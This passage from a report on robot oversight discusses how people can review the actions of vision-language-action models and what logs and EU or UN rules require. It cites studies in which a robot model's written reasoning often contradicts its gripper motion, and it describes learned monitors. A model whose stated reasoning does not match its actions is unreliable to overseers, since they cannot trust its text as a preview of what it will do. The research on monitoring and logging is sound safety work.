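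By the same calculation, it is better to show people only the chunks that a monitor has flagged. At Safe-Guard's rates, about one flagged chunk in seven would be bad, compared with one in a hundred of all chunks. If missing a bad chunk is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the reviewer should catch 87% of the bad chunks they see. Allowing for those the monitor missed, that is 72% of all bad chunks, compared with 35% for a reviewer who sees every chunk. Blocking every flagged chunk without review would catch 82%, so in this example adding the reviewer lets a few more bad chunks through but also allows about three quarters of the good chunks that were flagged. The estimate assumes that flagged chunks are as easy to judge as the motions in Rosen and colleagues' experiment, but chunks that a monitor has trouble classifying may well be harder.

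## Subtasks, drawn paths and predicted video as units for review

Many robot systems produce something larger than an action chunk before the robot moves, such as a subtask described in words, a path drawn on the camera image, a video of the expected result or a call to a named skill. A person could approve one of these instead of the chunk, but only if it covers enough time, makes sense to them and determines what the robot does next.

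| Unit | Time it covers | What the reviewer sees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action chunk (π0) | 0.5 seconds executed | Hundreds of numbers | What the arm will touch |
| Subtask | About 2 seconds or more | A short sentence | Route, speed, force and grip |
| Drawn path | One movement | A line on a camera image | Speed, force and distance from the camera |
| Predicted video | About 1 to 2.4 seconds | Images of the expected result | Force, and anything outside the picture |
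| Skill call | One movement to a whole task | A function name and its inputs | Everything inside the skill |

### One subtask and its chunks

Black and colleagues trained π0 partly on descriptions of segments of robot motion about two seconds long, and for some long tasks a separate model supplied the next step. Hi Robot, a 2025 system from the company that developed π0, also splits the work between two models, and a user can correct it during the task with remarks such as "that's not trash". π0.5 generates the subtask itself, and Gemini Robotics 1.5 can also generate a text description of a step before it acts.

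Suppose a π0 robot takes two seconds to carry out the subtask "pick up the plate". It executes 100 actions from four chunks:

| Time | Actions | Motion | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 s | 1–25 | The arm reaches toward the plate | What the arm passes over |
| 0.5–1 s | 26–50 | The gripper opens beside the rim | Which side of the plate it approaches |
| 1–1.5 s | 51–75 | The fingers close | How hard they squeeze |
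| 1.5–2 s | 76–100 | The arm lifts the plate | How high and how fast |

When a person approves the sentence, the model has not yet predicted any of these chunks, so each chunk can respond to a new image and the approval stays valid longer. But the person is approving only a goal, and the motion could still go wrong in any of the ways in the last column.

Approving subtasks is much faster than approving chunks. At five seconds per approval, a one-minute task would take three and a half minutes with 30 two-second subtasks, but 11 minutes with half-second chunks. A subtask written as a sentence, such as "pour the bleach into the glass", can also reveal a harmful purpose that half a second of motion would not.

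Some written text is replaced sooner, however. DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short passage of reasoning before it acts, produces a new passage for every chunk of ten actions, which is every half second in the Libero simulator. A person reviewing the reasoning would have to read one passage per chunk.

### Motion that does not follow the words

Approving a sentence is useful only if the robot does what the sentence describes. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepThinkVLA in 1,509 simulated episodes. They took the passages that stated an intention to grasp or release something, about 81% of the total, and checked whether the fingers moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction during the next chunk. The fingers did so in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in 76.1%. When the stated intention was to release,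 the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

The 76.1% figure probably overstates the problem, since a robot that has written "grasp the bowl" may need several half-second chunks to reach the bowl. Some of the contradictions could also come from text that describes a later step. Even so, the text does not reliably predict what the gripper will do in the next half second.

Correcting the text did not help the robot either. Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that steers the model toward accurate statements as it generates text. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a separate test, the robot succeeded in 86 of 100 episodes with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. A test this small could miss a real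 effect of up to about ten points.

Nearly a third of DeepThinkVLA's original statements about its grip were wrong, yet it completed 79% of its episodes. A reviewer who stopped the robot at every false statement would therefore often do so unnecessarily.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger link in the same model. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated episodes across ten tasks for each condition.

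| Instruction | Written reasoning | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct object | — |
| Correct | Wrong object | −20.8 |
| Wrong | Correct object | −38.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong object | −85.8 |

When the robot received a wrong instruction, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost. The reasoning text therefore affects the robot's actions, but a reviewer who approved correct reasoning in such cases would still see many failures.

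The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image whether it should turn on the stove. In many other simulated tasks, the goal is largely clear from the scene, and the robot can do without the text. Together, the results suggest that DeepThinkVLA's text can influence which object the robot goes for but gives little information about when the gripper will open or close.

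Other models may follow their text more closely. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another, and carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time. They also cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting a robot's reasoning once per attempt, using people's feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

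π0.5 should also follow its text more closely, because it predicts actions without using the original task. But *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) points out that a VLA may ignore its language input altogether, or may lack the skill the words call for.

Karnik and colleagues found that correcting the written reasoning of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, changed its planned motion. In one case, the model approached a yellow left-turn arrow and generated text calling for acceleration because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers substituted text that called for stopping, the planned path slowed toward a stop. Steering the model's reasoning during simulated drives reduced the collision rate on the 300 hardest clips from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 clips, the rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be due to chance.

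Text and motion can also agree without the text having caused the motion. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of an Alpamayo model, one with additional reinforcement learning and one without, on 200 driving scenes. The additional training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning was no better or got worse. Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can work out its motion separately and write a plausible explanation alongside it. Agreement may be enough for someone approving a single turn. But if the text does not drive the motion, agreement in ordinary scenes is weak evidence that the two will match in an unusual one.

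### Making the motion match

In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a version of π0 that writes its own subtasks always wrote correct ones on familiar tasks, and most failures came from the actions. For example, the text might say to pick up the soup while the gripper went for the cream cheese. One remedy is to check the motion against the text before the robot moves.

Their method, SEAL, works in three steps:

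1. The model generates ten possible action sequences for the current subtask, each lasting until the model would next stop to write.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model compares the final image with the subtask, and the robot executes the first sequence that passes.

SEAL checks a whole subtask at a time, so it can detect when a robot makes reasonable-looking movements toward the wrong object. It improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. It took 347 ms with ten candidates. The predictions came from the same kind of simulator that ran the test. A real robot would need a learned video model or a detailed digital copy of the scene. The vision-language model can also misjudge small contacts between the gripper and an object.

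Developers can also train for agreement between a model's written plan and its actions. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, CoRAct, in *From Reasoning to Action*. The model writes down its next movement and the point in the image where the gripper should end up. During training, it generates several action chunks from different random noise, and software rewards those that match the written movement and whose predicted image shows the gripper near the stated point. A small network then learns to choose starting noise that leads to such chunks, so the robot needs to generate only one chunk at a time when it runs.

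In simulation and on a real robot, CoRAct completed more tasks than other models that write out their reasoning, and its motion matched its text more closely. It could also follow text from a stronger vision-language model in unfamiliar situations, so it might follow a step that a person had corrected. But training rewards the model for matching the text only in movement, gripper command and end point, not in other details such as how hard the gripper squeezes.

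Timing can reduce this agreement. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tested a version that writes its reasoning asynchronously, while the robot keeps moving. Its actions generally depended less on the reasoning than the ordinary version's did, probably because the text described an earlier moment. If a person takes five seconds to approve the text, it could be out of date in the same way unless the robot waits.

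### Drawn paths

A line drawn on an image shows the route, which an instruction like "pick up the plate" leaves out. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes a model that plans a path for the gripper on the camera image before it acts. A user can replace this path by drawing a line of up to five points, and the model then predicts its actions from the marked image. If the planned path crosses a full glass, the user can draw one that goes around it.

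This makes a correction much easier than editing 700 joint positions, and more precise than typing "go a bit further left". The line is also easy to compare with what the robot does afterwards, because software can track the gripper in later images.

A path drawn on a flat image does not determine the gripper's height or distance, though. From a camera above the table, a path that clears a glass by 10 cm can look the same as one that hits it. The line also has no timing, so the reviewer cannot tell how fast the arm will move. It usually shows the gripper's path but not the elbow's.

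Some marks constrain the robot's motion less than others. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes policies that accept subtasks, small movements described in words, points on the image or complete gripper paths. A point directs the policy's attention, for example to the one of two identical cups it should pick up, but the gripper does not have to pass through the point. In *GT-VLA* (2026), a vision-language model chooses the target and software turns it into a path. The path steered the robot better than giving it the target directly, including in unfamiliar situations.

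A person might have to correct MolmoAct often. *ChunkAct* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that MolmoAct succeeded in 1.5% of attempts on LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark that changes the instruction or swaps the positions of objects, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. Nobody redrew MolmoAct's paths in this test, and the result does not show how many failures began with a bad path.

### Predicted video

Some models predict both the robot's actions and what its cameras will see. A reviewer can understand a clip of a glass tipping over without explanation, and each second of video takes about a second to watch. The model that Cai, Liu and Rong tested plans 2.4 seconds at a time, about five times as much motion as a π0 robot executes from each chunk.

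How closely the video matches the robot's motion depends partly on how the model produces the video. If the model predicts it from a finished chunk, as in Shan and colleagues' automatic monitor, the video is a forecast of what that chunk will do. A model that generates the video and the actions together can produce two that disagree, so the reviewer might approve a video of one motion while the robot carries out another.

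A video predicted from the correct actions can still be wrong. In *MiraBench* (2026), people judged 210 clips from DreamDojo-14B, a model that predicts robot video. Only 30.5% showed the robot completing the specified task. The share was 56.4% for clips of a humanoid doing longer tasks and 2.0% for simple pick-and-place clips. Motion quality was good or excellent in 60.4% of all the clips, but in some the robot moved smoothly without bringing the gripper toward the target.

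*Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) reports similar problems, including videos that ignore the stated goal or skip an essential stage, such as making contact before moving an object. A reviewer could reject a safe motion because the video shows a mistake the robot would never make. More dangerously, a reviewer could approve a motion that would cause a collision because the video shows a successful grasp.

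These tests assess only the videos, not how often a robot's prediction matched what it did next. Shan and colleagues' results give an indirect estimate of that. Their monitor's balanced accuracy on the policy's own chunks was about five points lower with predicted images than with images of the true outcome. A person's accuracy might drop more, because the images predicted for a real robot soon became blurry.

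### Skill calls

General-purpose language models can control robots by writing code or calling named skills, such as "walk to the table" or "grasp the cup". Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that such models hold the top two places in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models together loaded only five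 dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

A person can read a function call before it runs, and a program can check it against a list, for example by asking for approval whenever the input is a knife. But a function's name does not show what it does, so if a model calls code it wrote during practice, the reviewer also needs to see that code.

Xu and colleagues show how much a single call can contain. An earlier system, Harness VLA, made 24.2 calls per task on average, but only about a fifth of them moved the robot. The rest mostly read stored notes or examined the scene. A person who reviewed only the movements would therefore approve about five calls per task, which would take 25 seconds at five seconds each.

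The paper's own system, ChunkAct, reduces the total to 8.3 language model calls and raises success from 78.8% to 83.8%. It borrows the term "action chunk" for a series of complete skills, such as finding an object, grasping it, carrying it and putting it down. One call can start the series, and the language model regains control only if a stage fails. This leaves fewer points at which a person could step in. A stage counts as failed when it misses its goal, so a robot that did something dangerous but met the goal would continue to the next stage.

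The call also doesn't fully specify the robot's motion. ChunkAct locates the objects only when the skill runs, so the person approves "put the cup on the shelf" without knowing the exact positions. For difficult contacts such as a grasp, ChunkAct hands control to a VLA, which generates ordinary action chunks.

Developers may not always choose the form of control that is easiest to read. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks by supervising an existing controller. More recently, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reported the opposite result with GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model had a 25% success rate on a simple test when it chose from predefined movements, and 90% on a harder test when it controlled the robot more directly from camera images. This was one company's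 small experiment, and better predefined movements might have done better. But if direct control keeps its advantage, developers will have a reason to give up calls that a person can read.

### Starting before the instruction ends

The robot may even start moving before the whole instruction has been spoken. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) describes an addition to existing VLAs that processes a spoken instruction word by word. One part finds the image region that the words so far refer to, and another determines when there is enough information to begin. After "pick the tomato on top of the drawer and", for example, the robot has been told what to pick up but not where to put it. The software can then predict a chunk for each of several likely regions and execute only the opening actions that these chunks share.

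On five tasks with a real arm, Premover cut the average time from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds, including the time spent speaking. The robot succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with 81% when it waited for the full instruction. With 100 attempts each, that difference could be chance. When the robot started at the first word, it succeeded in only 66% of attempts and took 65.5 seconds on average.

Premover was trained to decide when to start moving, using labels that mark the earliest word at which the target is clear and a first movement makes sense. A condition at the end of the sentence can therefore come too late to stop the robot from starting. If someone says "pick up the knife once I've moved my hand", the robot could begin reaching after "knife". A person who wants to approve the plan before the robot moves has to make it wait for the whole sentence, which took an average of 5.8 seconds at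 speaking speed on one set of Libero tasks.

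## What has to be logged, and what the rules require

A recorder can save a chunk while the robot carries it out, so logging avoids the waiting that slows review. A useful log has to include both the proposed chunk and the robot's actual motion, because the two can differ.

### An accident that the chunks would not show

Suppose a robot in a canteen kitchen is putting a glass on a shelf. It sends commands at 50 Hz, and a barrier filter steers its gripper around obstacles. At time zero, the cameras capture a clear shelf. At 120 ms, the robot starts executing the chunk based on that image and moves the glass straight ahead. At 200 ms, a worker reaches in for a cup. The filter detects the hand at 300 ms and pushes the gripper to the left, which swings the robot's elbow out to the right. At 500 ms, the elbow hits the worker's shoulder.

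A log of chunks alone would contain 50 actions that lead to the shelf, none of which brings the elbow near the worker. An investigator could easily conclude that the worker walked into the arm. A fuller log would correct this:

| Record | What it adds in this case |
|---|---|
| Images and joint readings the model received | The shelf was clear when the model made its plan |
| Instruction and any subtask | The robot was putting the glass away, not handing it to someone |
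| Versions and settings of the model and the filter | This version of the filter did not cover the elbow |
| Random noise behind the chunk | The investigator can try to regenerate the chunk |
| Proposed chunk, with an identifier | The planned path went straight to the shelf |
| Commands sent, each with its chunk and position in that chunk | The commands left the plan at 300 ms |
| Corrections and filter interventions | The filter caused the swerve, not the model |
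| Measured joint positions | The elbow swung out and stopped abruptly at 500 ms |
| Images from during the movement | The worker reached in after the model had made its plan |
| Times from a single clock | The filter took 100 ms to respond to the hand |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues measured a camera delay of 51 ms. With that delay, a recorder that timestamps images on arrival would show the hand at 251 ms, and the filter would appear to have responded in half the time it actually took.

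An investigator who has the observation and the noise can also rerun the model on altered inputs, for example to find out whether the robot would have stopped if the hand had been visible. An exact repeat generally also requires the same software and hardware, because small rounding differences can change the output. Customers of a closed model may have the chunks but not the noise or the exact model version, so they would need the developer's help.

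Pre-VLA can reject several candidate chunks before one runs, so its log has to include the rejected chunks as well as the executed ones. In PHIL, a person can take over by hand, so the log has to show who or what was in control at each moment. The recorder also needs its own power supply, because an emergency stop that cuts the robot's power could otherwise erase the last second of data before the accident.

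### Actions are cheap to store and images are not

If a robot has 14 joint values per action, a chunk of 50 actions takes 2.8 kB at four bytes per number. If it also has four cameras that produce colour images of 480 × 640 pixels, each uncompressed image takes 0.92 MB at three bytes per pixel. One set of four images therefore takes 3.7 MB, as much as about 1,300 chunks.

The table assumes two predictions a second. The last column covers 2,000 hours, roughly a year of single shifts.

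| Data | Per second | Per hour | Per 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed chunks | 5.6 kB | 20 MB | 40 GB |
| Random noise, stored in full | 5.6 kB | 20 MB | 40 GB |
| Commands sent, at 50 Hz | 2.8 kB | 10 MB | 20 GB |
| Measured joint positions, at 50 Hz | 2.8 kB | 10 MB | 20 GB |
| Raw images, only those the model used | 7.4 MB | 27 GB | 53 TB |
| Raw images, all of them at 50 Hz | 184 MB | 664 GB | 1,330 TB |

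A year of logs, excluding images, fits on a cheap drive. Even ACT, which predicts a chunk of 100 actions at every control step, would produce only about 1 GB of chunks an hour. Storage cost is therefore little reason to discard the chunks, including the actions the robot never executes.

Saving only the images the model used cuts the volume by a factor of 25 and keeps what an investigator needs to explain each chunk. But it leaves half a second between images, and in the canteen example the worker reaches in and gets hit within that gap. Ordinary video compression would greatly shrink the full record, but it discards detail, so the model might produce a different chunk if rerun on the saved images. A developer could avoid this by compressing each image first and giving the model the decompressed version, though that adds latency and could affect performance.

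Another option is to overwrite old images and keep them only when something triggers the recorder. This works for collisions that the robot detects but works badly for delayed harm, such as when the robot leaves a pan handle sticking out and someone knocks it an hour later.

### What common tools save

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot-learning library, saves a recording as a table with one row per time step. Each row holds the joint readings and a single action, and separate video files hold the images. The standard format has no column for the other 49 actions in a 50-action chunk. For training, the software assembles chunks from successive rows, so each one contains the actions recorded at those steps rather than a model's predicted chunk.

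In LeRobot's asynchronous mode, a server predicts chunks and a program on the robot queues their actions. Where a new chunk overlaps the queue, the program can take a weighted average of the old and new actions. The routine log messages mainly concern timing, such as network delay and queue length. They help diagnose a late chunk, but a developer has to add code to save the actions in it.

ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, includes a recorder that saves the messages programs send one another. The recorder can save a whole chunk if the policy publishes it as a message, but if the policy publishes one command at a time, the rest of the chunk is lost. Likewise, the recorder saves the filter's interventions only if the developer makes the filter publish them.

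Both tools can therefore store most of what an adequate log needs, but neither produces such a log by default. They are mainly for collecting training data and finding bugs, and recording the executed action is usually enough for that.

### The European Union's AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, relate to logging and approval. They apply only to AI systems that the law treats as high-risk.

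The first rule, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, requires that a system can record "events" automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and follow its performance after sale. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. It doesn't specify whether a robot's events are actions, chunks, completed tasks or collisions.

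Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs "under their control", which may exclude logs that stay on a customer's robot. Other laws can change the period, especially data protection law, which matters for a robot whose cameras film people at work.

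The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, and stop it "in a safe state". The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to verify a match. A robot maker can therefore meet these requirements without having anyone approve the robot's movements.

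These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. For sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also moved machinery, including robots, to a part of the Act where Articles 12, 14 and 19 no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements reflecting those articles to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

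### When a robot counts as high-risk

A robot does not become high-risk just because a VLA controls it. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two conditions, and a system has to meet both:

1. The AI is a safety component of a product under one of the listed safety laws, or is such a product itself.
2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product.

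A VLA could meet the first condition even if nobody sells it as a safety device, because a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that decides where a farm machine sprays chemicals. The software may be meant to save chemicals, but a mistake could hurt someone nearby. The draft also counts "timing or latency errors" as malfunctions, which seems to cover a chunk that arrives too late. The Commission published the draft before the Omnibus, which kept the test based on failure.

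The second condition is harder for a VLA to meet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists the kinds of machinery that need special assessment procedures. The list omits robot arms but includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the special procedures apply only to those systems.

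A learned monitor such as Safe-Guard, whose purpose is to prevent harm, therefore seems more likely to count as high-risk than the VLA it checks. If a VLA only moves the arm and conventional software handles safety, the VLA may not be high-risk. The classification depends largely on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation's main list of definitions leaves out. The term might cover any trained network, or only one that keeps learning after its sale.

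The Machinery Regulation excludes robots built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that come under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws. It is an open question whether a humanoid that does housework counts as a household appliance.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, well before the new AI requirements. Its most relevant rule on records covers machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. Their control systems must allow the recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software that performs a safety function, and this data must remain available for a year.

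In the canteen accident, this rule would probably cover the filter's decision to push the gripper aside, if the robot counts as self-evolving. It would not clearly cover the chunk, the images the chunk was based on or the elbow's measured position, because the VLA's job was to put away a glass. A robot maker could therefore keep the record of the filter's decision, which a chunk log lacks, and discard the chunks.

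Under the rule, manufacturers keep the data only to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. This provision does not give an injured worker the right to see the data.

Other provisions help establish which software was running. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years from each upload.

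| Rule | What the records cover | How long | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events in high-risk systems; no longer directly applicable to machinery | At least 6 months | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Decisions by software that performs a safety function | 1 year from collection | From 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | Interventions and versions of safety software | 5 years from upload | From 20 January 2027 |
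| Machinery Regulation, future AI requirements | Matters that reflect the AI Act, including its logging rules | Depends on the Commission's text | By 2 August 2028 |

None of these rules specifies the action, the chunk or the subtask as the unit to record, and none requires a person to approve each movement. The closest to an approval rule is the Machinery Regulation's section on starting, which normally requires a person to start a machine deliberately and to restart it after any stoppage. But a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard, so a robot that pauses for 73 ms between chunks should not need a person to restart it each time.

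The regulation also comes close to requiring a preview. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a form they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". A grid of 700 joint positions probably would not qualify, but a written subtask or a path drawn in a headset might. Under another provision, the information for controlling a machine must not overload the operator, which is a reason not to display 7,200 chunks an hour.

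### Recorders in automated vehicles

Rules for automated vehicles are more specific. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). S&P Global reports that the regulations require vehicles to carry data recording systems.

The *DSSAD guidance document* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes what such a recorder stores. The recorder keeps time-stamped events, such as when someone switches the driving system on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system can handle, and when a fallback takes over. It also stores continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision.

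GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed amendment to the draft regulation that would require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. On the four-camera robot, 14 seconds of raw images would take about 2.6 GB, compared with 664 GB for an hour, so it would be practical to keep every image around an accident without compression. The seven seconds before the trigger would cover about 14 executed chunks.

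The approach is harder to apply to robots because of the trigger. A car that hits something has almost always had an accident, whereas a robot arm touches things all day as part of its work. A threshold low enough to detect the robot's elbow brushing someone's shoulder might also trigger whenever the robot puts down a heavy pot. Even for cars, the working group still had to clarify what a near miss is and how recording it would improve safety, according to notes from a March 2026 meeting on GlobalAutoRegs.

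The same notes give a sampling rate of 10 Hz for the next stage of event data recorders, which store crash data. At that rate, a recorder on a 50 Hz robot would save one command in five and could miss a swerve lasting less than a tenth of a second. The commands take only 10 MB an hour, so there would be no reason to sample them so sparsely.

The vehicle rules also differ from the Machinery Regulation in purpose and access. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the recorder is mainly meant to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, but its data can also serve other purposes, including liability. The site's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page adds that the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so an investigator should not need the manufacturer's private tools.

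*Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an earlier industry document from the engineers' association SAE, defines a minimum set of data and a common format. SAE notes that without a human driver, the automated system may be the "only witness" of a collision. The same could be true of a robot that works alone at night or with only the person it injures.

### A black box for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the system's internal state, so that an investigator could work out what the robot did and why.

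The proposal predates VLAs, and "internal state" means something different for them. A recorder can store which rule applied in a robot that follows written rules, but no single number in π0 represents the decision to go left around a cup. Storing the observation, noise and chunk might allow an investigator to reproduce the decision, but that would not explain why the model made it. A written subtask would be easier to understand, although Karnik and colleagues' results show that a model's text can be a poor guide to its motion.

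IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, so a manufacturer can set a target for each group. A robot that explains its task in words could rate well for users but badly for investigators if it discards the commands it sent.

There appears to be no published investigation from 2025 or 2026 in which the logs of a VLA-controlled robot were decisive. Nobody has yet shown from a real accident which of these records investigators don't need.
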